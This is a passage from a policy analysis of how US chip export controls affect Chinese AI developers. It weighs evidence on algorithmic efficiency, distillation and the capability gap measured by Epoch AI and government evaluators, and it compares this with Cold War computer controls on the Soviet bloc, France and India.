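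Some algorithmic improvements help more when a developer has more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments, together with published results, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. A developer confined to small models would have gained much less from this change. However, many of the other improvements tested depended little on scale, and developers in both countries already use transformers. The finding therefore doesn't show that the next improvement will favour whoever has the most chips.

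### How much compute it takes to find a method

A shortage of chips could also slow the search for better methods, because testing them takes compute. DeepSeek tried 8-bit training on two smaller models before using it for V3. The larger had about 230 billion weights and trained on roughly a trillion tokens. Based on the compute per token that Zhao and colleagues give for a model of that size, one run took about 4% of the compute for V3's main training. The comparison also needed a second run in 16-bit numbers, and it showed that 8-bit training increased the model's error by less than 0.25%.

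Some techniques do well in experiments but are still abandoned. DeepSeek developed a new number format to reduce traffic between chips, and it worked well in tests on models with about 7 billion weights. The engineers dropped it because converting the numbers could have made data transfers take 50% to 100% longer. Zhao and colleagues say that testing every technique on full-scale models would have been too expensive.

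Yet many useful methods take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. About half would have been possible even if their inventors had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek's H800 cluster had 256 times as many chips as the eight-chip limit.

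A catalogue of successful methods leaves out failed attempts, so it understates how much compute it took to find the methods that worked. Barnett also found that the compute required doubled every year among innovations that needed a substantial amount. Even so, his results make it unlikely that the controls have come close to stopping Chinese research on algorithms. The controls probably slow this research most where methods must be tested at large scale.

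In a 2024 interview that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites, two years before the leaked minutes, Liang Wenfeng said that money was not the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but almost any developer hindered by them would have the same interest.

Scarcity very probably pushed DeepSeek to design V3 around its hardware and to waste little, but the evidence suggests that the effect was limited. For the controls to have backfired on balance, the resulting efficiency gains would have to outweigh the loss of all the chips the company went without. DeepSeek's largest saving came from a design that predates the controls, and much of its most original engineering made up for restrictions on the H800. Loosening the controls would therefore be much more likely to speed DeepSeek up than to slow it down by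 making it complacent.

### Learning from stronger models

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that distillation transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, which then outperformed their original versions. DeepSeek used about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. The total of 4.3 billion tokens is about 0.03% of the text in V3's main training.

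The small models were cheap to improve because DeepSeek had already paid to train V3, turn it into R1 and generate the examples they were trained on. A Chinese company that trains its model on an American model's outputs can avoid much of that expense because the American developer has borne it.

It is difficult to measure how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It does not estimate how much this helped. A developer could also collect answers deliberately by sending an American model many questions. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's compute, but that difference also reflects better methods, so it can't be used to measure how much distillation helped.

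Developers can also learn from published research which approach works, without testing the alternatives themselves. Sometimes it helps just to know that an approach works. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that longer reasoning greatly improved a model's results, but it kept most of the method secret. DeepSeek still had to find its own training procedure, but it knew that the search was worthwhile.

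Both forms of learning make the best Chinese models less dependent on China's own supply of chips. Extra imports may shorten the lag by less than the months-gained formula suggests, because Chinese developers would have learned some of the same things from American models anyway. Learning from others reduces the need for chips most when a developer is behind, and less as it approaches the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

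Companies that learn from others still need chips. Guo and colleagues write that teaching a model to reason requires hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and "sufficient computational resources" for reinforcement learning. R1-Zero trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, and its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that time. A company with more chips could have run that training on more problems, or tried several versions at once, while learning just as much from American models.

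## The gap between Chinese and American models over time

Chips, better methods and copying all affect how good Chinese models are, and tests measure only their combined effect. Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months Chinese models lag behind the best American ones, and most recent estimates fall between four and nine months.

### Epoch AI's comparison by country

The longest series of estimates of the gap uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Through late 2025, this lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

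The average doesn't show how the lag changed over time. The table shows how long Chinese developers took to pass five American models, based on Epoch AI's published scores, which run to May 2026.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model to score higher | Release | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 |
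| o1 | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 |

These times can be longer than the lag under Epoch AI's rule. Kimi K2.6 took eight months to pass GPT-5, but its lag on release was about five months, because no American model had scored more than a point above it until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release.

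The pace of Chinese progress is harder to judge from these scores. From R1 to Kimi K2.6, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points in 15 months, or 10 points a year. The world frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But R1 was an unusually strong release, and measured from May 2024, the Chinese pace is about 13 points a year.

### Tests by the American and British governments

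The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests Chinese models itself. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it isn't a disinterested party. Its method comes from school testing, where the same statistics estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

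On this scale, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4-Pro's. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older. In DeepSeek's own earlier results, V4-Pro matched American models only about two months older.

The choice of tests explains the disagreement. Changing the tests moved the estimate by six months, while the statistical error is 28 points either way, or about half a month at the recent American pace. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Eight months is the more believable figure because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could pick which results to report.

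Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Zhipu model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That result is hard to reconcile with CAISI's May chart, which showed the gap widening. The Decoder had already noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. But the GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning, where V4-Pro had done badly, so some of the apparent narrowing may come from the change in tests.

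Chinese models have been closest to American models in mathematics for some time. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, on problems from a Stanford mathematics competition, and it scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. But it solved 56.2% of a set of real software problems, while GPT-5 solved 63.0%.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reported that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. AISI also ran ten simulated attacks on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven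 months older.

The headline range makes V4-Pro look better than it is. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber skills even when it came out. AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

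Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, might rival the best American systems. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them on cyber tasks. In a 32-step network attack, K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. These results cover only cyber tasks, and the two institutes didn't convert them into a lag in months.

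### Open and closed models

AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The open models it tested were Chinese and the closed ones American, so its result also describes the gap between countries. That gap is the one that matters here because chip controls apply to countries. The two gaps could easily differ. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear while China stayed just as far behind. Alibaba has also kept some models closed, including Qwen3-Max, so open models don't represent all Chinese ones.

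The size of the gap between open and closed models depends heavily on whether it is measured in months or points. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points on the capabilities index, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month lag is shorter because the American frontier had just risen by about 9 points in five months, so models at the level the open ones had reached were still recent.

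### The lag and the rule changes

| Rule change | The lag around that time |
|---|---|
| October 2022, first controls | Before the series begins |
| October 2023, H800 restricted | Rising to 14 months in May 2024, then down to about 4 by January 2025 |
| April to July 2025, H20 sales stopped and allowed again | 7 months to pass o1, then 9 to pass o3 |
| January 2026, H200 licences loosened | 8 months to pass GPT-5 |
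| November 2026, remote access restricted | Too recent to show an effect |

The gap shows no visible break at any of these dates. Its largest change, the fall from 14 months to about 4, came after controls were tightened. A naive causal reading would imply that losing access to the H800 helped Chinese developers catch up.

The delay between buying chips and releasing a model makes that reading unreliable. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on H800s and released it 14 months after BIS restricted them, so the fall in the lag was partly due to chips sold before the tightening. Companies also stockpile chips when they expect a new rule, which delays its effect further. The rise in the lag during 2025 could be a delayed effect of the tightening, but it could equally be the result of a strong year for American developers. The January 2026 loosening can't have affected these scores through new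 hardware, because almost no licensed H200s arrived before the last score.

Epoch AI finds that the American frontier also began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. American spending on computing power was growing quickly too. A faster frontier shortens a lag measured in months even if the gap in points stays the same. For example, a country 8 points behind trails by almost 14 months when the frontier gains 7 points a year, but by about 7 months when it gains 14. This effect could explain much of the fall in the lag after May 2024.

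Smuggled and rented chips also weaken the comparison, because they reduced the effect of each tightening of export controls. Mahadik (2026) writes in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the hardware traces could challenge the belief that China is catching up, if its leading developers still depend on Nvidia's best chips. Distillation also ties Chinese progress to American releases, and could keep the lag fairly steady while chip supplies rise or fall.

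An economist would normally compare China with a similar country not subject to the controls, but there is no close match. French developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely, but Mistral's Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 142 that DeepSeek's updated R1 scored the same month. Access to chips therefore isn't enough to put a country near the frontier. France differs from China in too many other ways, including the size of its technology companies, for the comparison to show what China would have done without controls.

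### Whether the series could show an effect

The logarithmic formula gave a gain of 0.3 to 0.6 months for the roughly 120,000 H200s that reached China in 2026. At 14 points a year, that is less than one point. Epoch AI treats scores one point apart as equal, so even a perfectly timed comparison would not show the gain.

Releasing all 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would gain Chinese developers 1.2 to 2.9 months, or about 1.4 to 3.4 points, which would still be hard to detect. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of frontier progress. The error in a comparison between two models is probably smaller, because some of the uncertainty seems to shift all recent scores together. But since late 2024, Chinese developers have taken anywhere from four to nine months to pass an American model, and one good release could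 hide a two-month gain or be mistaken for one.

By the same formula, three million H200s would change the gap by 4 to 10 months, which would probably be noticeable if it lasted for several releases. The absence of a break in the trend is therefore some evidence against very large effects from past rule changes, though the delays and leaks weaken it. This evidence is too weak to distinguish no effect from an effect of two or three months.

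### A comparison inside China

Comparing Chinese developers with each other avoids some of these problems, because they face the same American rules and the same advancing frontier. If better chips matter a lot, developers whose models match Nvidia's Blackwell chips should do better than those whose models match the older Hopper chips or who train on Chinese chips.

Such a comparison has to use the specific models that Unemployment Labs tested, not other models from the same developers. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score of any Chinese model in Epoch AI's table to May 2026, at 151.6. Moonshot's K3 is one of the six models that match Blackwell, but K2.6 isn't, and Financial Express reports that K2.7-Code, from the same family, builds on weights from the Hopper period. K2.6 probably shouldn't be counted as a Blackwell success. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, also from April,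 scored 150.2 and 149.9. Neither is among the six, so their scores don't show what Blackwells contributed.

The government tests are more useful because they cover two of the six Blackwell models and GLM-5.2.

| | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Hardware trace | Blackwell | Probably Hopper | Blackwell |
| Lag on CAISI's general tests | 8 months | 6 months | – |
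| Lag on AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months | – |
| Exploit-writing score | – | 24% | 32% |
| Average steps in the network attack | – | 11 | 17 |

GLM-5.2 did better than one Blackwell model and worse than the other. Its "probably Hopper" label is also uncertain, because press accounts of the hardware study don't name the Zhipu model that matched Hopper, and Zhipu also trains on Chinese chips. The evidence that K3 was trained on Blackwell is stronger, because Soha reports that a rented GB200 system closely reproduced 13 rows of K3's surviving starting weights.

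V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are very close. CAISI compared them on eight tests, and GLM-5.2 led on six, mostly by less than the margin of error. Three of the eight tests were in mathematics, where CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 also came out two months after V4-Pro, and the frontier gains more than two points in two months.

Earlier scores help separate the effect of the developer from the effect of its chips. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was about 2 points ahead of Zhipu's GLM-4.7 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek then apparently moved to Blackwells and was roughly level with Zhipu or slightly behind, which is evidence against the new chips having given it a large advantage. Before K3, Moonshot already led Zhipu by 1.6 points early in 2026 and by 1.7 in April, so some of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 probably reflects the developer rather than the chips.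 K3 is also extremely large, with 2.8 trillion weights, and more or better chips may have made that size possible.

Other differences between the companies could easily outweigh the effect of the chips:

- A hardware trace shows the type of chip but not the number, and a company with 10,000 Hoppers can have more computing power than one with 2,000 Blackwells.
- Developers that can get Blackwells may also have more money, better engineers or better training data.
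- Many developers mix chips, as DeepSeek reportedly did for V4. Hugging Face cites reports that Alibaba uses its own chips alongside Nvidia's.
- More than 40% of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face give no public sign of their training chips, so outsiders can't easily add more models to the comparison.

The clearest case of training on Chinese chips, Meituan's LongCat-2.0, performs well below all three models in the table. This is consistent with the view that chips matter, but Meituan also has less experience at the frontier, and its hardware claim remains unverified. With only three or four models and so many differences between their developers, the comparison can't support an estimate in months. But it is evidence against the idea that moving from Hopper to Blackwell reliably puts a Chinese developer far ahead of its domestic rivals.

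### How much people use the models

A country can be only a few months behind in its best model but much further behind in how widely people use its AI. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model when it came out, but it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads in its first month as Kimi K2 Thinking.

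Neither downloads nor revenue is a good measure of use. One company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, and people who use Moonshot's own app don't download the model at all. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models because their developers charge less. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, tasks both models solved reliably cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. The difference was much smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. If Chinese developers charged a fifth as much on average for the same work, a tenth of the revenue would mean half as much use.

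Looser controls could therefore have a large effect on deployment that no measure of the lag between models would show. Comparing the number of tokens Chinese companies serve before and after a large delivery of chips would be a much better test. Data on waiting lists and limits on new customers would also help.

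## Cold War computer controls: the Soviet bloc and France

Epoch AI's scores for Chinese models go back only to 2023, but Western governments controlled computer exports to the Soviet bloc for more than thirty years, loosening and tightening the rules in that time. That history gives a much longer record of what access to foreign hardware did for a restricted country. In the 1960s the United States also blocked exports of large computers to France, an ally, because French scientists wanted them for designing nuclear weapons.

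### CoCom and its limits

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from communist states. Officials met every week, according to Michael Mastanduno's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). The committee put computers on its lists in 1958, and a member that wanted to sell a listed computer had to ask the others for an exception. No treaty bound the 17 members, and only the United States restricted the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

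CoCom aimed to deny the Soviet bloc technology that would narrow the military gap, or at least to delay its access, according to *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 1987 study *Balancing the National Interest*. The controls could therefore have achieved this without slowing Soviet civilian computing, where the public evidence is best.

### How the Soviet lag grew

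Soviet computing started out not far behind the West. The first Soviet stored-program computer, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC. The table compares it and later Soviet machines with their nearest Western counterparts. All the dates except the System/370's come from *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979).

| Type of machine | Western example | Soviet-bloc counterpart | Lag in years |
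|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 |
| Large transistorised computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, 1964 | 6 |
| Business computer series | IBM 1400, 1960–61 | Ural-10, 1965 | 4 to 5 |
| Computer with integrated circuits | RCA Spectra 70/45, 1965 | Medium-sized machines, 1972–73 | 7 to 8 |
| IBM's System/360 and its copy | 1965 | Ryad, 1972–73 | 7 to 8 |
| IBM's System/370 and its copy | 1971 | Ryad-2, expected 1979–82 | 8 to 11 |

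The pairs are only roughly comparable, and the last row relies on Goodman's forecast. But *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1987 study, gives a similar range. It puts the Soviet Union about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and not catching up.

A country that stays a fixed number of years behind the leader improves as fast as the leader does. If computer performance doubles every two years, the best machines in a country that stays eight years behind are always a sixteenth as powerful as the leader's.

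Most of the lag appeared before 1969, when Western controls were strict, but Goodman attributes it mostly to other causes. Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation and saw little need for business machines. The government stopped its own specialists from travelling and limited how far imported knowledge could spread at home. The Soviet military knew what its American counterpart was doing and could have had better transistorised machines sooner, so Goodman infers that it chose not to pay for them. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and M-220, the main military computers, in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series in about three.

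### Copying IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that ran the same programs. A railway yard that outgrew its computer could move to a larger one without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union's attempt at such a family, the Ural-10, was hard to program, and factories probably made no more than 1,000.

In December 1967 a Soviet deputy minister announced a new family of computers, and Moscow spent the next year persuading its East European allies to join the project. Some participants wanted an original design, but the East Germans were already copying IBM and wanted to continue. They prevailed largely because of software. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on programs for the System/360, and a compatible machine could run them. The West had no practical way to withhold software that thousands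 of customers around the world already had.

According to Goodman, the new machines, called Ryad (Russian for "series"), used IBM's instruction set but locally designed circuits. Some circuits may also have been copied, since the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* includes schematics of Soviet integrated circuits next to those of Texas Instruments.

Copying IBM's System/360 didn't save the Soviet bloc time. Its version, Ryad, took as long to develop as the original had. The Minsk factory withdrew the first Soviet model for redesign within two months, and the largest model didn't enter production until 1977. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the planned disk drives, printers and other attached devices. But by the late 1970s the Soviet bloc had several thousand Ryads, and disk storage and printers with Cyrillic letters were generally available for the first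 time. Far more people could use computers, although the bloc's best machines were as far behind Western ones as before.

### Looser controls, then tighter ones

The United States relaxed its controls in 1969. The Soviet Union had announced its new computer family more than a year earlier, so the loosening can't have prompted that project. It did allow more trade. In 1975 the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac 1106 computers, for about $5 million each, to handle international reservations, according to *Time*. In 1978 the US Commerce Department refused fewer than 5% of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union, according to *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a Hoover Institution study. Companies probably didn't apply for licences they expected the department to refuse, so the rules were stricter than that figure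 suggests.

The controls tightened again around 1980. Congress passed a new Export Administration Act in 1979, and CoCom's members agreed to stop granting exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December.

Some of the best evidence on the tightening comes from a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, who gave the West internal Soviet documents in 1981. From 1976 to 1980, Soviet procurement agencies filled more than 3,500 requests from industry for foreign hardware and documents. About 70% of the items they obtained in the West were under export controls. The share was about the same in 1981–85, under stricter rules, which suggests the tightening didn't close the illegal routes.

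But the share doesn't show how much got through, because it would stay at 70% even if the total had halved. Soviet officials expected to meet more than 5,000 requests in the later period, though the National Academies' panel warned that they had reason to exaggerate their success. The panel also thought it was too early to judge the latest changes to the controls.

The lag stayed at roughly 5 to 10 years through both changes. Neither can have transformed Soviet computing, but an effect of a year or two could easily go undetected in such a wide range.

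### Why more access didn't close the gap

Soviet planning gave factories little incentive to make useful computers. A factory's most important target might be the number of central processors it built, with printers and disk drives second, so managers made processors first. If they beat the target, planners could raise it the next year. Customers couldn't switch to another supplier, so factories gained little by repairing machines or helping customers use them.

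Goodman gives examples of how this affected users. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, while an American company would do it within days. An institute in Uzbekistan put a Ryad in a room without air conditioning, where it overheated and worked three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was making more computers than it could support, so importing more would have done little to help such users.

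Imported office equipment ran into similar problems. A 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

None of these accounts quantifies how much of the lag the controls caused. Goodman and Levin and colleagues put internal causes first, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on CoCom's lessons for China, also denies that the Soviet Union fell behind because it lacked access to key technologies. ChinaTalk disagrees, saying CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes." AFSA cites Moscow's hard lobbying against the controls as indirect evidence that they succeeded. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders wanted the technology, but it is weaker evidence that they could have used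 it to catch up, because they would have had reason to oppose even controls that only made purchases slower and more expensive.

Foreign technology clearly helped the Soviet military, which could put its best people and equipment on a few projects. Two Soviet defence ministries calculated that it saved them about $800 million worth of research in 1976–80. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* cites estimates given to Congress of far more than $100 billion in military research. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because these figures cover different things and the National Academies' panel found the Defense Department's calculation unconvincing.

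### Whether copying made things worse

A country that copies a product must wait for the original and then spend years reproducing it. By the time Ryad went into production, IBM had already replaced the System/360 with the System/370, which Soviet-bloc engineers then began copying. The panel thought this reliance on outdated Western technology might have maintained or even widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing. If so, tighter controls could have helped Soviet engineers in the long run by forcing them to design their own machines.

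The record before 1967 makes that doubtful. The Soviet-designed Ural-10 was four or five years behind its IBM counterpart. The fastest Soviet machine, the BESM-6 of 1965, could calculate about as quickly as Control Data's 3600 but was much less powerful than the company's 6600, released a year or two earlier. Slow memory and unreliable peripherals reduced its performance further. Copying also gave the Soviet bloc IBM's software, which its own programmers could hardly have replaced.

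Japanese companies copied IBM's design too, and Goodman calls them the most successful at it. Their machines had to be good enough to win customers from IBM. That suggests copying did less harm than the lack of competition among Soviet producers. It is unclear whether stricter controls would have reduced copying, since Soviet engineers could study IBM's published documents even if they couldn't buy its computers.

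### What the Hoover study shows

Writers often cite Levin and colleagues for the claim that researchers found no large effect of controls on the Soviet Union. They write in their summary, without a citation, that even studies designed to look for one "did not find substantial evidence that U.S. policies produced significant impacts." In the body they rely heavily on Gustafson's *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), which examined a decade of Soviet technology policy, including five experiments in managing innovation, and drew lessons for export controls.

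Gustafson's study is good evidence about why the Soviet Union used imported technology badly. It doesn't measure how far the country would have got without controls, and it appeared too early to judge the tightening of controls in the 1980s. His advice that wider controls would need careful justification also applied only as long as Soviet innovation policy stayed ineffective.

Levin and colleagues add that the gap didn't close after controls loosened in 1969 or tightened ten years later. Only the 1969 result counts against the controls, because nobody would expect tighter rules to help the Soviet Union catch up. They also accept that short lists of specific technologies can delay access to them, and they don't question the need for such lists. Their study therefore supports the claim that broad controls made little visible difference to a country that made poor use of its imports, which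 is narrower than the claim people often take from it.

### France and the hydrogen bomb

France was a member of CoCom and could buy most American computers. The United States objected only to their use in designing nuclear weapons at the French Atomic Energy Commission. A presidential directive of April 1964 made it policy to refuse equipment that would directly help build a strategic nuclear force not committed to NATO, and Washington then blocked the sale of Control Data machines to the commission. The company's 6600 was the fastest computer in the world at the time, and weapons designers wanted such machines to simulate nuclear explosions because they could rarely carry out real tests.

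France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The policy had been in force for four years and four months by the hydrogen bomb test, so it can't have delayed the bomb by more than that. The delay was probably much shorter. The French government didn't support work on the hydrogen bomb until 1966, and French physicists still had to find a design that worked. A faster computer could have helped them check their ideas sooner, but it would not have given them the idea they were missing. A tip from a foreign source helped them succeed sooner.

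According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*, the West's controls on China were even stricter than those on the Soviet Union from the Korean War until 1957. China couldn't buy American computers in the 1960s either. It still tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test. France had much better access to Western technology but took eight and a half years. Slower computers may have delayed French designers by months, but they can hardly explain most of the difference.

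The United States later changed its policy. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* documents American help that began under President Nixon. Control Data asked to sell the commission's weapons division a 7600, the successor to the 6600. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger wrote that the French government attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to the sale. The 1964 directive still meant the sale might be refused. But France already had the hydrogen bomb, so the 7600 could at most have helped to improve it.

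The refusals also gave France a reason to build its own computers. The other main reason was that the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's largest computer maker, in 1964. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul to create a national computer industry. The plan produced a new company, CII, which built some American designs under licence and developed its own business computers. CII never made a rival to Control Data's largest machines, and in the mid-1970s the government merged it with the French subsidiary of Honeywell, another American company.

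CII had little protection from foreign competition. Unlike the blockade that sheltered French cotton spinners from British competitors, the refusals affected a single customer, and IBM could still sell to everyone else in France. Goodman writes that computer makers in most other Western countries also struggled against American competitors, even in their home markets and with some government protection. The French experience is therefore weak evidence about what a country achieves when a ban removes foreign competition from its whole market.

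### What carries over to AI chips

Gustafson thought the most important question about imported technology was whether a country could absorb it, spread it and build on it, which the Soviet Union mostly couldn't. Chinese AI developers have trained models only months behind the best American ones, and buyers in China pay several times the foreign price for scarce servers. Extra hardware should therefore help Chinese developers much more than it helped Soviet computer users. In 2023, Levin and colleagues thought some Soviet-style organisational problems also held back Chinese innovation, but Chinese models released since then make those problems a weak reason to expect little from imported AI chips.

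Soviet agencies also often wanted foreign machines to copy. The National Academies' panel thought a few stolen units usually helped little with that, because copying an advanced chip depends on manufacturing skill that can't be learned from the finished product. An H200 is useful without being copied, so the Soviet trouble with copying is better evidence about Huawei's prospects than about what imported chips do for DeepSeek. The panel made an exception for manufacturing equipment, since a few precision machines can produce large quantities of other goods. Chip-making tools fit that exception today, so loosening controls on them could have a longer-lasting effect than selling finished chips.

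A weapons laboratory could do important work with one large computer, so a single smuggled machine could defeat the purpose of a control. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips, so a leak has to be much larger to matter as much. On the other hand, the panel thought an absolute embargo was possible only for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, such as supercomputers. AI chips are expensive, but manufacturers make millions of them a year, and smugglers appear to have moved hundreds of thousands into China.

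China also has extensive trade and travel with the West, whereas the Soviet Union had almost none, according to *The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* describes the United States and China as far more evenly matched than the Cold War rivals were. Both differences make it easier for China to find substitutes, which would reduce the effect of tightening or loosening controls.

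The Cold War evidence is also too imprecise to answer the question about AI. Historians can estimate the Soviet lag only to within several years, while most recent estimates put the Chinese lag in AI at between four and nine months. Historians could not detect the effect of a control that set Soviet computing back by six months, yet a delay of that length would be about as large as the current gap between Chinese and American models.

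## Supercomputer controls in India, Russia and China, 1987 to 2016

American supercomputer controls are a closer precedent for AI chip controls than most Cold War export controls, because both required sellers to get a licence for hardware above a set speed. Between 1987 and 2016, the US government refused machines or chips to India and China. In the 1990s, it also repeatedly raised the speed threshold for both countries and Russia.

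### India and the Cray

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy an X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer, from the American company Cray. US officials refused because they feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles. They instead let India have the one-processor X-MP/14, which was about half as fast, for weather forecasting under close supervision.

The Indian government then set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). Its first task was to build a computer with a peak speed above 1,000 megaflops, or a billion calculations a second on numbers with fractions, according to *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019). C-DAC delivered a 64-processor PARAM 8000 in August 1991, about four years after the refusal. India had designed the computer but used British microprocessors called transputers, which engineers could easily link together.

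The PARAM 8000 with 256 processors had a peak speed of about 1,000 megaflops, compared with about 470 for the Cray X-MP/24. The PARAM reportedly reached only 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs. The Cray would also have run below its peak, but probably by less, because programmers didn't have to divide each job among hundreds of processors. The two machines may have been about equally fast on work that divides easily, with the Cray well ahead on the rest. An often-repeated claim that the PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray can't be right, because its peak speed was only about twice the Cray's.

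The PARAM was nevertheless a usable product. C-DAC had sold 30 of them by the mid-1990s, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. Later models used American processors. Computerworld's *india agency offers build to order supercomputer* reports that C-DAC switched from Sun Microsystems' chips to IBM's and designed only a few parts itself, such as a communications chip made in a foreign factory.

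It is hard to tell how fast the later machines were. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) reports that the PARAM 10000 could perform 100 billion operations a second and was the second-fastest computer in Asia. A few months later, US Energy Department officials put the PARAM series at about 2 billion. They may have been describing an older model, and India had not let them test the machines.

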